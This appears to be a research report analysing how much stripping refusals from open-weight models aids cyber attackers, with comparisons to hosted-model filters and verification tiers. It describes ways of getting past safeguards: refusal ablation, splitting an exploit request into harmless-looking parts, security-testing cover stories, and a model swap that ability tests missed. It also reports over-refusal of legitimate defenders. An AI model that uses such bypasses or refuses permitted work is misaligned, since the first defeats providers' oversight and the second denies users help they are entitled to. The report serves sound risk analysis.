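The design of *Willing but Unable* (2026) would separate a model's willingness from its ability more cleanly. The study prompts code-writing models of three sizes for programs that contain one well-known type of database flaw. For each of 1,260 outputs, it records whether the model refused, whether it produced complete and valid code, and whether scanning software finds the flaw. However, this tests only whether a model can write a flawed program, which is a very different task from exploiting a flaw in someone else's.

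Halloran publishes only totals, so his figures can't show whether models were more reluctant to help with evasion than with, say, moving through a network. But the intact Llama-3.1-8B failed to help with only about 19 requests in 1,000. Even if all 19 had concerned evasion, it would still have helped with about 81 of the 100 evasion requests.

### Questions chosen because they sound harmful

In the other comparison, the same Llama model went from almost no compliance to almost complete compliance. For *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the safety organisation FAR.AI built software to measure how much danger a model's refusals hide. Ideally, they would have asked models realistic dangerous questions and checked the answers against experts' answers, but they knew of no such benchmark and thought publishing one would be risky. They instead measured the two factors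 of usable ability separately and multiplied them.

To measure willingness, the researchers had a language model write questions about malicious cyber attacks, kept 516 that a safety classifier had marked as unsafe, and counted how many of these each model answered. To measure skill, they used multiple-choice questions about cyber security from a public benchmark designed as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Models seldom refuse these questions because they are harmless in themselves, and the researchers also scored the answers in a way that ignored refusals.

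The main text reports results for biology, and the appendix gives the cyber figures. The last column shows the safety gap calculated from them.

| Model | Cyber accuracy, intact → stripped | Compliance, intact → stripped | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.03 → 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 → 0.46 | 0.01 → 0.98 | 0.45 |
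| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.57 → 0.58 | 0.12 → 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.62 → 0.62 | 0.05 → 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.58 → 0.97 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.21 → 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.61 → 0.62 | 0.21 → 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.21 → 0.99 | 0.50 |

Removing refusals changes accuracy by at most 0.01 but raises compliance by 39 to 97 points. The safety gap comes entirely from the models' willingness to comply, and their skill determines only how useful that compliance is to an attacker.

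Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1 percent of Dombrowski and colleagues' questions before its refusals were removed and 98 percent afterward, yet in Halloran's test the intact version had already helped with 98.1 percent of requests. Differences between the two sets of requests probably explain most of this gap. Dombrowski and colleagues kept only the questions that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, considered unsafe. Meta also trained the Llama models, so the filter may well have selected questions that Meta had taught them to refuse. One of these questions is about disrupting industrial equipment, which is almost certainly a request for help with an attack, whereas Halloran's requests came from a catalogue of techniques that defenders also study.

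The judges also differed. Dombrowski and colleagues used a model built to detect whether an answer complies with a harmful request, while GPT-4o decided whether an answer would help with an attack. Using one judge to score the answers to both sets of requests would show how much of the difference comes from the judge and how much from the requests. Still, a swing from 1 to 98 percent is too large to blame mainly on the judge, so no single compliance rate describes how an intact model treats "cyber requests".

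The safety gap grows with model size in both families, which Dombrowski and colleagues treat as their main finding. The cyber gap grows for two reasons. Larger models know more, so the answers that refusals used to block are more useful. Removing refusals also worked less well on the smallest Llama model, which has 1 billion parameters and still declined 29 percent of the questions afterwards. If it had answered all of them, its gap would have been about 0.35 instead of 0.24. The remaining growth, from 0.35 to 0.51 in the 70-billion-parameter version, is due to greater knowledge.

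The gap is 0.51 at both 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, even though the larger model is more accurate. The researchers couldn't use their most effective method of removing refusals on the larger model, and the method they used left it refusing 13 percent of the questions. If it had answered them all, its gap would have been about 0.59. The gap therefore stopped growing more because of the researchers' equipment than because of the model, and a better-equipped group would probably find a larger one.

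A model that guesses at random gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so the smallest Llama's accuracy of 0.36 reflects little knowledge. Adjusting the scores so that guessing counts as zero gives a safety gap of about 0.10 for the 1-billion-parameter version and 0.39 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The adjusted gap grows nearly fourfold with size, compared with about twofold in the published scores.

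But the measure has a deeper problem, which the researchers acknowledge: it multiplies willingness on harmful questions by skill on harmless ones, and so assumes that a model answers both kinds equally well. If models know less about the harmful questions, the real gap is smaller. Multiple-choice questions also test whether a model recognises a correct statement, but an attacker needs a model that can use it. Such a test can miss damage too. In the experiment, one way of removing refusals left Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the cyber questions almost unchanged, at 0.44 against 0.46, but lowered the rated quality of its answers to simple trivia questions from 0.93 to 0.70.

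### Removing refusals compared with training on the task

In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) of University College London compared removing a model's refusals with training it on security tasks. To find out whether refusals get in the way of legitimate security work, they wrote 30 defensive tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code and judging how serious a reported flaw is. They added 20 general questions and 10 requests for unauthorised activity, which a safe model should decline.

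The results are averages over three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion to 3 billion parameters. The intact models refused 17 percent of the defensive tasks and scored 0.46 out of 1. One form of refusal removal reduced refusals to 11 percent and raised the score to 0.50. It also raised unsafe compliance, the share of unauthorised requests that the models answered with something like instructions, from 0.10 to 0.47. Training on 240 examples of security tasks eliminated refusals on the defensive tasks and raised the score to 0.87, with unsafe compliance at 0.13.

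The small effect on the security score is about what we would expect from the refusal rate. If a refused task scores zero, the intact models must have averaged about 0.55 on the 83 percent of tasks they attempted. Removing every refusal would then have raised the overall score to about 0.55, and cutting refusals to 11 percent would have raised it to about 0.49, close to the measured 0.50. The gap between 0.55 and a perfect score came from tasks the models attempted and got wrong, which removing refusals does not fix.

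On the defensive tasks, telling the intact models that the work was authorised helped nearly as much as removing refusals. Isaac and Gervais found that refusals also fell to 11 percent and the score rose to 0.47, with no increase in unsafe compliance. A random alteration to the models, included as a control, had the same effect on refusals and the score. The scores of 0.46, 0.47 and 0.50 are so close that it isn't clear removing refusals improved the security work.

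The pilot experiment supports the same conclusion. On a shorter set of tasks, all three Qwen models scored 0.08 to 0.12 lower after refusal removal, though two of them scored higher after it in the main experiment. Isaac and Gervais also repeated the test on the 1.5-billion-parameter version with different random settings. Its security score was 0.46 before removal and 0.47 after, while its unsafe compliance rose from zero to 0.53. The models became more willing to comply every time, but their skill changed only slightly, rising in some tests and falling in others.

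The score of 0.87 for task training calls for more caution. The scoring software checks whether an answer mentions the required concepts, and the training examples were synthetic and covered the same kinds of task, so some of the gain may come from learning how a good answer sounds. Isaac and Gervais also ran a small check in which the models had to write code repairs that passed automatic tests. The intact and stripped models each passed one of four tests, and the trained model passed two. This is consistent with the main result, but four repairs are too few to tell how large the real improvement is.

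These models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones might have less to learn from 240 examples. OpenAI used a far stronger model and far more training but got almost no improvement on capture-the-flag challenges. This is probably because, as Wallace and colleagues suggest, GPT-OSS had already been trained extensively to use tools, whereas the small Qwen models had plenty of room to improve. Neither experiment tested offensive tasks that an intact model tends to refuse. Isaac and Gervais deliberately left out malware, evasion and credential theft, so their results can't show how much a model without refusals would help with those.

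The change in unsafe compliance is also based on few requests. With ten requests and three models, 0.10 is 3 answers in 30 and 0.47 is 14 in 30. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but the software only looked for language resembling a procedure and did not check whether the procedure would work.

### A swapped model whose ability scores did not move

The largest model tested by Halloran or by Isaac and Gervais has 14 billion parameters, and the models that Dombrowski and colleagues used date from 2024. An incident in November 2026 allows a comparison on a current model. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026), an intruder replaced the company's copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a stripped version that was already publicly available. For a little over two days, the stripped version answered customers who believed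 they were using the original.

Prime Intellect then tested the substitute on three public sets of harmful requests. The substitute refused 3 of the 653 requests, while the original model refused 600. The company says results were unaffected on two tests of ability, one with graduate-level science questions and one in which the model uses tools to complete tasks.

This agrees with the academic work, and it comes from a stripped model that someone put into use, not one made for an experiment. But Prime Intellect doesn't publish the ability scores, so readers can't tell whether "unaffected" means identical or just close. The company had also just been broken into and had reason to reassure customers about the quality of what they had received. Neither ability test covers hacking. Because the three sets contain general harmful requests, the fall in refusals doesn't show how the original model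 treated attack requests in particular. Llama-3.1-8B also refused nearly everything on one of these sets.

Anyone monitoring a hosted model only with ability tests would have missed the swap. Prime Intellect advised customers to review the model's output from those two days if their products depended on its refusals.

A model's behaviour can also change while its ability scores stay level. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), a draft from July, compares intact and stripped versions of two models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, on an economic decision task. The intact models never refused in 10,800 decisions, so there were no refusals to remove, but the stripped versions still decided differently. The stripped Gemma became less confident and the stripped Qwen more confident. None of the versions had any real skill at the task, so the experiment can't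 show whether stripping raises or lowers skill.

A hacking attempt that runs for hundreds of steps also involves many decisions, such as when to abandon an approach or check a result, and a change in the model's confidence might help or hurt those decisions. None of the before-and-after studies tested this, because none ran a leading 2026 model with its refusals removed through a cyber range.

### When removing refusals pays off

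In all of these comparisons, removing refusals changed willingness by much more than it changed skill. How much an attacker gains therefore depends mostly on how often the intact model refused that kind of request. If stripping leaves skill untouched and ends refusals completely, the gain is:

gain in usable ability = skill × share of requests that the intact model refused

GPT-OSS refused none of the capture-the-flag challenges, so the gain from removing refusals was zero, whatever the model's skill. Llama-3.1-8B refused at most about 2 percent of Halloran's requests but 99 percent of those from Dombrowski and colleagues. The formula also shows why the question becomes more important as models improve. On requests that the intact model refuses, any increase in skill widens the safety gap by the same amount, while on requests that it answers, everyone who downloads the model gets the increase,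 whether or not they remove its refusals.

Removing refusals can reduce a model's skill, and even a small loss matters when the intact model rarely refused. Suppose that the removal takes away a fixed fraction of the model's skill and makes it answer everything. The attacker then gains only if that fraction is smaller than the share of requests that the intact model refused. Halloran's less damaging change reduced general performance by 2.2 percent on average, so it would help with any kind of request that the intact model refuses more than 2.2 percent of the time. The more damaging change reduced performance by 13.4 percent, so it would help only where the refusal rate is above 13.4 percent. These thresholds are rough because losses on hacking tasks may differ from losses on general tasks.

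Most of the technical tests fall below even the lower threshold. *PentestEval* recorded refusals in fewer than 1 percent of its exploit-writing runs, so removing refusals for that work could easily leave an attacker with a slightly worse tool. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99 percent of the openly harmful questions in the Safety Gap study, so an attacker would gain there even if removing refusals destroyed nine tenths of the model's skill.

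## Which security requests do hosted models help with, and which do they decline?

If an open-weight model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can try a hosted model before turning to an open model with its refusals removed. Removing refusals adds little if the hosted model helps, so the value of removing them depends partly on which requests companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decline. During 2026 both companies expanded their programmes for verified security professionals, so whether a hosted model helps now depends on who is asking as well as on what they ask for.

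### What the providers rule out

OpenAI's general rules, *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban using its services to destroy, compromise or breach someone else's system. They also ban scams, impersonation and "unsolicited safety testing". Users may not build profiles of people from private information without their authorisation, which covers much of what an attacker does in targeting. The rules concern what people do to others and don't list exploits or malware by name, so the same exploit can be acceptable for a tester who has the owner's permission and forbidden for an intruder.

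Anthropic's policy also depends on permission. Since a 2025 update, it has banned maliciously compromising computers and networks but allowed people to look for vulnerabilities if they have consent, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*.

Permission is hard for software to enforce automatically because it doesn't show in the text of a request. Anthropic instead sorts requests by activity. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, a help page from July 2026, describes two kinds that Anthropic blocked on its Opus and Sonnet models. It classes bulk data theft and writing ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files for payment) as prohibited, because defenders have almost no use for them. It classes exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive tools as high-risk dual use, because professional testers do these things every day. Approved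 users could apply to have the second kind of block lifted, but not the first.

Hosted models help everyone with most ordinary security work. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists secure code review, fixing known problems, sorting security alerts and finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code. It warns that Anthropic's filters may interrupt malware analysis or work to confirm that a flaw is exploitable.

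Anyone may ask Claude Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, but its filters block the same search in a compiled program, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their software and attackers often don't. Access to source code is a rough guide to intent, because attackers can read open-source code as easily as anyone else, and a defender who finds a suspicious program on a server usually has only the compiled version.

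Most blocking happens outside the model. A detector reads Fable 5.1's internal activity in every conversation and sends anything that looks related to hacking to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. The model's own trained refusals, the only safeguard an open-weight model has, seem to matter much less. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests about sensitive subjects when Anthropic tested it without these filters, though that test covered 16 policy areas and not security work in particular.

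### Refusals that respond to wording

A model that can't check whether a user has permission may judge a request by how much it sounds like an attack. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) from the data company Scale AI measured how this affects defenders. They collected 2,390 requests to AI models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The organisers had approved the exercise, so every request came from someone with a legitimate reason to ask.

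The models refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B 6.6 percent. The models refused 30.5 percent of requests containing one of eleven words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 percent of other requests. The study's headline figure of 2.72 is the ratio of these two rates. The researchers call the two groups equivalent in meaning, but they were different requests from different moments in the competition, so some of the gap may come from what the students wanted rather than their wording.

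The attack words also explain only a small part of the refusals. The overall refusal rate of 12.2 percent implies that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained one of these words, and those requests account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. The researchers also trained software to predict which requests the models would refuse. It scored 0.57 when given only the attack words and any mention of authorisation, and 0.83 when given a numerical summary of each request's overall meaning, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models evidently reacted to a general resemblance to harmful requests, not to a list of forbidden words.

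The models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students indicated that they were authorised, for example by mentioning the competition or the defending team, and 11.6 percent of the rest. When the researchers rewrote those requests without the mention, refusals fell to 13.7 percent. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat such claims as a trick, since people trying to get round refusals often make them. Requests with both an attack word and a claim of authorisation had the highest refusal rate, 50 percent, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten of them.

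However, GLM-5.3 and the models in the terrorism tests helped more with harmful requests when the user claimed a legitimate purpose. This is compatible with the earlier evidence if a claim of authorisation makes a harmful request look better and an innocent one look more suspicious. That would be a poor way to sort users, because anyone can falsely claim authorisation.

The refusal counts may include some helpful answers. Campbell and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it matched any of a set of phrases, including warnings that something was "potentially dangerous" or "potentially malicious". A helpful explanation of how to lock down a server or how a piece of malware works could easily contain one of these phrases. This may be why system hardening, which hardly resembles an attack, had the highest refusal rate of any task at 43.8 percent, followed by malware analysis at 34.3 percent.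 The rate for log analysis was zero.

To check the software, three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand. The software marked 50 percent of them as refusals and the researchers 35 percent, and the two agreed on 80 percent. These figures imply that 35 of the 100 answers the software marked as refusals were not refusals, and that it missed 5 refusals among the other 100. This doesn't quite support Campbell and colleagues' conclusion that their published rates are upper bounds, because the sample must have contained an unusually high share of apparent refusals. The software marked only 12.2 percent of the full set as refusals. If the same error rates hold there, the two kinds of error roughly cancel and the true rate is still about 12 percent, while the effect of attack words shrinks from 2.7 times to about 2.

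All three models date from 2024, and current hosted models have separate filters, so the rates are weak evidence of how often defenders are blocked today. But Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's filters still block some harmless work, though less than Fable 5's did at launch. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

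### Checking the person instead of the words

Providers can verify a customer, which a model reading a request cannot do. OpenAI does this through a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026, its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) extended the scheme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and announced a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive on security work. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still forbids approved users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and doing destructive or unauthorised testing.

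In August OpenAI divided Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives members general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Daybreak Red adds offensive work and models trained for it. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reported that the first of these models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, can find previously unknown flaws and combine exploits into a longer attack, and that OpenAI designed it to refuse some higher-risk dual-use tasks less often.

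Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, went to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers in November. OpenAI claims that it beats GPT-6 Astra, the company's general flagship, on most security tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). People without special access therefore get Astra, which refuses advanced requests. With its safeguards off, Astra broke into the British institute's hardest cyber range.

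Anthropic makes the same separation with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is on general sale with the filters described above. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and Anthropic gives it only to people and organisations it has vetted. When the filters stop a security request to Fable 5.1, most versions of the service pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filters triggered consistently in all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so it concludes that Fable 5.1 gives a would-be attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

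The filters on hosted models block a strong ability to write exploits. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built complete exploits in 222 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 built 50, nearly as many as Mythos Preview, which scored well above Opus 4.8 in the American institute's tests. A member of the public can therefore probably get more help writing exploits by downloading GLM-5.3 than by paying for Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 comes from a much stronger model.

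On 6 October Anthropic merged its programme for verified users with Project Glasswing, which had given selected organisations access to the Mythos models. The merged programme has three tiers. The table shows how Anthropic's rules apply to different requests. It leaves out the top tier, Specialized Access, which is for organisations with permission to test critical systems such as power grids or flight software.

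| Request | Anyone | Defense Access | Red Team Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a type of flaw, reviewing code, fixing known problems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finding flaws in one's own source code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analysing malware | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Confirming that a flaw is exploitable | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Developing a working exploit or an offensive tool | No | No | Yes |
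| Penetration testing with the owner's permission | No | No | Yes |
| Deploying ransomware | No | No | No |
| Anything with a stated malicious purpose | No | No | No |

The table has no row for evasion because Anthropic doesn't mention it in its tier descriptions. Red Team Access covers adversary emulation, which means imitating a known group of attackers to see whether the defenders notice. That is hard to do without trying to avoid detection, so help with evasion, like help with exploits, is probably available only to approved testers. Attacks on a named victim are prohibited in every tier unless the victim has agreed to them.

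Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers of access. According to the December version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an individual can get Defense Access by proving their identity and describing their work, and the company aims to decide within two days. Only organisations can apply for Red Team Access. A testing firm needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for reporting a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can show a recent contract, report or client reference. Up to 75 people per organisation can use Red Team Access, and up to 25 can use Specialized Access.

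An attacker could still apply under a false identity or steal an approved customer's account. Anthropic requires members to use multi-factor authentication and to replace access keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. It also keeps records of members' use by default so it can look for abuse.

Anthropic tested the effect of the tiers on Claude Opus 5.5 with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges that each require a model to plan and carry out an attack in several stages. The model tried each challenge five times under each set of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results:

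| Access | Attempts with a block | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the model succeeded 67.6 percent of the time without any safeguards, so Red Team members lose nothing on these tasks. The results also confirm that the trained refusals contribute little, because a model that often refused on its own would have scored below 34 out of 50 with the filters removed.

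Anthropic ran this test on its own product, and nobody in it tried to get past the filters. Outside testers hired by the company did try with Fable 5.1 before its release. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws, and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its staff got useful pieces, such as fixes and explanations, by asking for things that Anthropic allows without revealing their goal. Four of those sessions ended in an exploit, but only after a weaker AI model had supplied the critical part. Another firm, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to put 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions to Fable 5.1 and got useful information on two, both dual-use.

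### How much of a penetration tester's work hosted models cover

People who think removing refusals gives attackers little extra help often argue that hosted models already help professional penetration testers with most of their work, so an attacker with a plausible story could get the same help. A penetration test is an attack that the owner of a system orders to find weaknesses before a criminal does. The tester studies the target, looks for flaws, tries to exploit them, sees how far into the network they lead and writes a report. A real intrusion has the same stages, apart from the report.

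The claim is fairly well supported for testers with Red Team Access. Opus 5.5 completed 68 percent of the CyScenarioBench attempts without being blocked, and a tester who corrects the model's mistakes as it works should get further. But that figure comes from a single benchmark of ten challenges, run by the company that sells the access.

An unverified tester can have source code checked for flaws, get a type of vulnerability explained and probably have most of the report drafted. These tasks could easily account for more than half of the requests in a job. But when unverified testers asked the model to carry out an attack, all 50 attempts were blocked. With Defense Access, the only tier open to someone who works alone, the model helped in 4 of 50 attempts.

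Tests of whole attacks understate how much hosted models help a person who works in small steps. This is because a single block can end the attempt, while a human tester would do the blocked step by hand and carry on. But the filters focus on exploitation and running the attack, the steps an unskilled attacker is least able to do alone.

The very low refusal rates in *PentestEval* reflect only the models' trained refusals. Anthropic now also runs separate filters on its strongest models, so these rates are a poor guide to what an unverified customer gets at the end of 2026.

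Testers' own accounts are consistent with this. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes how a block on hacking-related content stopped his work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He applied for verification and a few days later got approval for dual-use work, with some conditions. In November, according to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complained that even the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails. People who run into limits are more likely to write about them than people who don't, so these accounts show that legitimate work does get blocked, but not how often. They also don't show what share of testers' working hours goes to tasks that hosted models block.

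The claim that hosted models help with "most" of penetration testing is therefore well supported for approved professionals. For unverified customers, it is plausible for reading, explaining and checking, but wrong for exploitation and live attacks. Attackers are unverified customers unless they can pass verification or take over a verified user's account.

### What happens when hosted safeguards tighten

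Stricter filters on hosted models, like bans, increase the uplift from a stripped model by making the attacker's alternative worse. For an openly malicious task, the stripped model is more useful when fewer cover stories get past the hosted provider.

The effect is different for requests that reveal no purpose, such as a request to exploit a given flaw. An intact open-weight model answers these about as often as one with its refusals removed, so an attacker can use the intact model and gains almost nothing from removing refusals, however strict hosted safeguards become. Stricter hosted safeguards push this attacker towards open-weight models in general, but they make removing refusals worthwhile only where hosted and intact open-weight models both refuse.

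A stripped model can also work with a hosted one. In the Trajectory Labs tests, Fable 5.1 supplied harmless-looking parts and a weaker model turned them into an attack. A weaker model that refuses nothing would suit that role well, and an attacker might need it only for the few steps that the hosted model's filters block. How much this helps the attacker depends on how hard those steps are. Anthropic expects that weaker models would produce comparable results without Fable 5.1. If so, the hosted model contributed little in these cases. The testers were reproducing exploits for flaws that were already public, and the hosted model's contribution could differ for a new flaw.

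Tighter restrictions also affect legitimate users, and verification is open to only some of them. Individuals can't get Red Team Access. Anthropic also takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and it considers each applicant's legal environment. An honest freelance tester, or an honest firm in a country that Anthropic considers risky, may therefore have to choose between doing the blocked work by hand and running an open-weight model. CBS News reported that Hugging Face's investigators used open-weight models in July after the filters on Anthropic's models misclassified their work as an attack.

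## What does a stripped model add in malware, evasion and targeting?

People who think removing refusals matters usually point to malware, evasion and targeting, where hosted models and intact open-weight models both refuse to help. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that open-weight models reduce the skill needed to write malicious code, help attackers adapt it to get past particular defences and let them personalise deceptive messages in bulk. He doesn't measure any of this. His main evidence that the models are capable is that DeepSeek-R1 scored over 90 percent on a multiple-choice test of attack knowledge, and he accepts that such tests have limits. Other researchers have measured parts of the problem, but very few used a stripped model.

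### Malware

An attacker needs malware that runs on the victim's computer, steals data, locks files or does other harm there, and still works on machines the attacker has never seen. Hosted providers restrict help with malware more than any other kind of help, and bar ransomware even for approved users.

Intact open-weight models also refuse most blunt requests. In *One Pass to Break Them All*, a paper from the AI security company Alice, Orr (2026) put 110 openly harmful requests to five such models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Twenty of the requests asked for malware and twenty for phishing material such as fake login pages. The rest covered subjects like chemical weapons and violent extremism. The models complied with 5.8 percent of the requests. After Orr removed their refusals, they complied with 98.0 percent, including all the malware and phishing requests.

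The intact models were less strict about malware than they were overall. Orr's results by subject include a sixth model, which its maker had already trained to drop its restrictions. Together the six answered 32 of 120 malware requests before Orr removed any refusals. The sixth model gave at most 20 of those answers, so the five ordinary models answered between 12 and 32 of their 100 requests. Orr suggests malware requests get through more often because the code overlaps with legitimate security tools. Stripping still raised compliance by at least 68 percentage points.

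But these figures don't show that the malware worked. Orr counted an answer as compliant only if it contained functional code, but an AI model judged this by reading the answer, and people then checked its decisions. Orr states that the test did not measure whether the output was correct or useful. He also capped each answer at 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, which is enough for a short malicious script but almost certainly not for a complete ransomware program.

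In tests the Financial Times ran with Alice in May 2026, a stripped version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code to steal credit card information, according to the story in The Irish Times. A stripped version of Meta's Llama 3.3 answered questions that the original refused, though the example in the story concerned a poison, not malware. The newspaper does not report whether anyone ran the card-stealing code, whether the intact Gemma 3 would have refused the same request, or how the code compared with samples already online. The tests show that a stripped model will answer, as Orr's larger test shows more clearly, but they can't be used to estimate uplift without those details.

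GitHub told the newspaper that it bans content that directly supports active attacks, but allows source code that people could use to develop malware or exploits, because such code has educational value. An attacker can therefore find a good deal of this material without an AI model. Google replied that the removal of refusals is a known problem for all open models.

Alice sells safety and security services for AI systems, so it benefits when companies worry about stripped models. Its result is still believable because FAR.AI found much the same jump with a different set of openly harmful questions. But Alice has less reason than an independent laboratory to find out whether the code is any good.

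Researchers have tested whether AI-written malware works, but mostly without stripped models. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes two such experiments. In the first, GPT-3.5, a hosted model, rewrote the source code of four types of existing malware. It produced 400 variants, of which 211 (53 percent) compiled into working programs. The researchers tested 160 variants against six antivirus products, and the rewriting only partly helped them avoid detection. In the second, GPT-3 produced 4,820 working variants, and antivirus software caught some of them.

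The researchers in the GPT-3.5 experiment supplied working malware at the start, so the experiment measures how well a model can vary a program, not write one from scratch. A model that fails half the time would not delay an attacker for long, because the attacker can ask again, but they have to be able to tell which program works.

*MalGEN* (2025) tested samples that open-weight coding models wrote while running on the researchers' own machines. The researchers submitted every sample to VirusTotal, which scans files with more than 75 antivirus engines. Depending on the model, no engine flagged between 43 and 48 percent of the samples. On average, about three to five engines flagged each sample.

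These detection rates are hard to interpret because they cover all samples, and low detection is alarming only for samples that work as malware. *MalGEN* warns that an unflagged sample is not necessarily harmless. But a program that does nothing harmful because the model got the code wrong would also pass every scanner.

No published test seems to have run and compared malware from the intact and stripped versions of the same model. There is strong evidence that stripped models comply and fair evidence that AI-written malware can run, but the two kinds of evidence come from different models. Stripping probably gives an attacker some working malicious code that the intact model would have refused to write. It is unknown how much of a stripped model's malicious code works, or whether it is better than what the attacker could have copied.

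10a Labs found only nine malware generators among 1,643 public projects built on stripped models. One had 25 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark. The malicious part of these generators is in the instructions and software around the model, not in any further training, so they can't be better at writing code than the models they use. Criminals may keep their best tools private.

### Evasion

Security software may stop malware that works on an unprotected computer. An attacker can ask a model what defences look for and how others have avoided them, or ask it to adapt a specific program until a particular product stops flagging it.

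Much of the advice a stripped model gives is already public, for instance in the ATT&CK catalogue. If a model refuses to explain a published technique, an attacker has to look it up, which takes some time.

Intact models seem fairly reluctant to help when the purpose is plainly malicious. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, some of which were for help getting past common defences. *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025) describes the security company Netskope's tests of three hosted models. GPT-3.5 wrote code to interfere with security software when the testers asked for it directly. GPT-4 refused, but complied when they described the task as security testing. GPT-5 wrote a safer program that didn't do what they had asked for.

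Netskope also tested whether evasion code from these models works. It asked for programs that detect whether they are running on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. Malware may check for this because analysts often study it on such machines. GPT-4's code gave the right answer in 10 of 20 trials on a common type of virtual machine, 3 of 20 on a cloud desktop and 18 of 20 on an ordinary computer. A program that always answered "no" would score 0, 0 and 20, so GPT-4's code was barely better than no check on the cloud desktop.

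In early tests, GPT-5's code was right in 18 of 20 trials on the cloud desktop. Netskope concluded that the main obstacle was shifting from unreliable code to the model's safeguards. The company sells security products and tested only one narrow task, but the difference between 3 and 18 successes out of 20 is too large to be chance. If the same shift happens across evasion, refusals will matter more as models improve. The best open-weight models have probably reached that point. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3-Codex, a later model than GPT-5, on short hacking tasks.

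Adapting a program to a real product is a different problem, because nobody knows whether a change works until they try it. *Mutate to Bypass* (2026) reports how often an automated system got malicious programs past seven security products, with 30 runs for each. For one program, it succeeded in 90 percent of runs against the weakest product and 13 percent against the strongest. Against one product, the success rate was between 17 and 23 percent for all three programs in the study.

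The same system with the same program produced this whole range, so the differences came from the products. Even good advice from a model can't tell an attacker in advance which result to expect. The attacker needs a copy of the product the victim uses and time to test changes against it until one works. Otherwise, each failed attempt may set off an alarm on the victim's network.

Evasion therefore seems to be limited more by repeated testing than by advice, though a model can save a great deal of work by making the changes between tests. An automated process can cope with a model that sometimes refuses, because it can ask again, but not with one that refuses every time. Stripping would matter if the intact model recognised the program as malware and consistently declined to change it, but would add little if the model treated each change as routine programming, as GLM-5.2 apparently treated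 exploit development over hundreds of messages.

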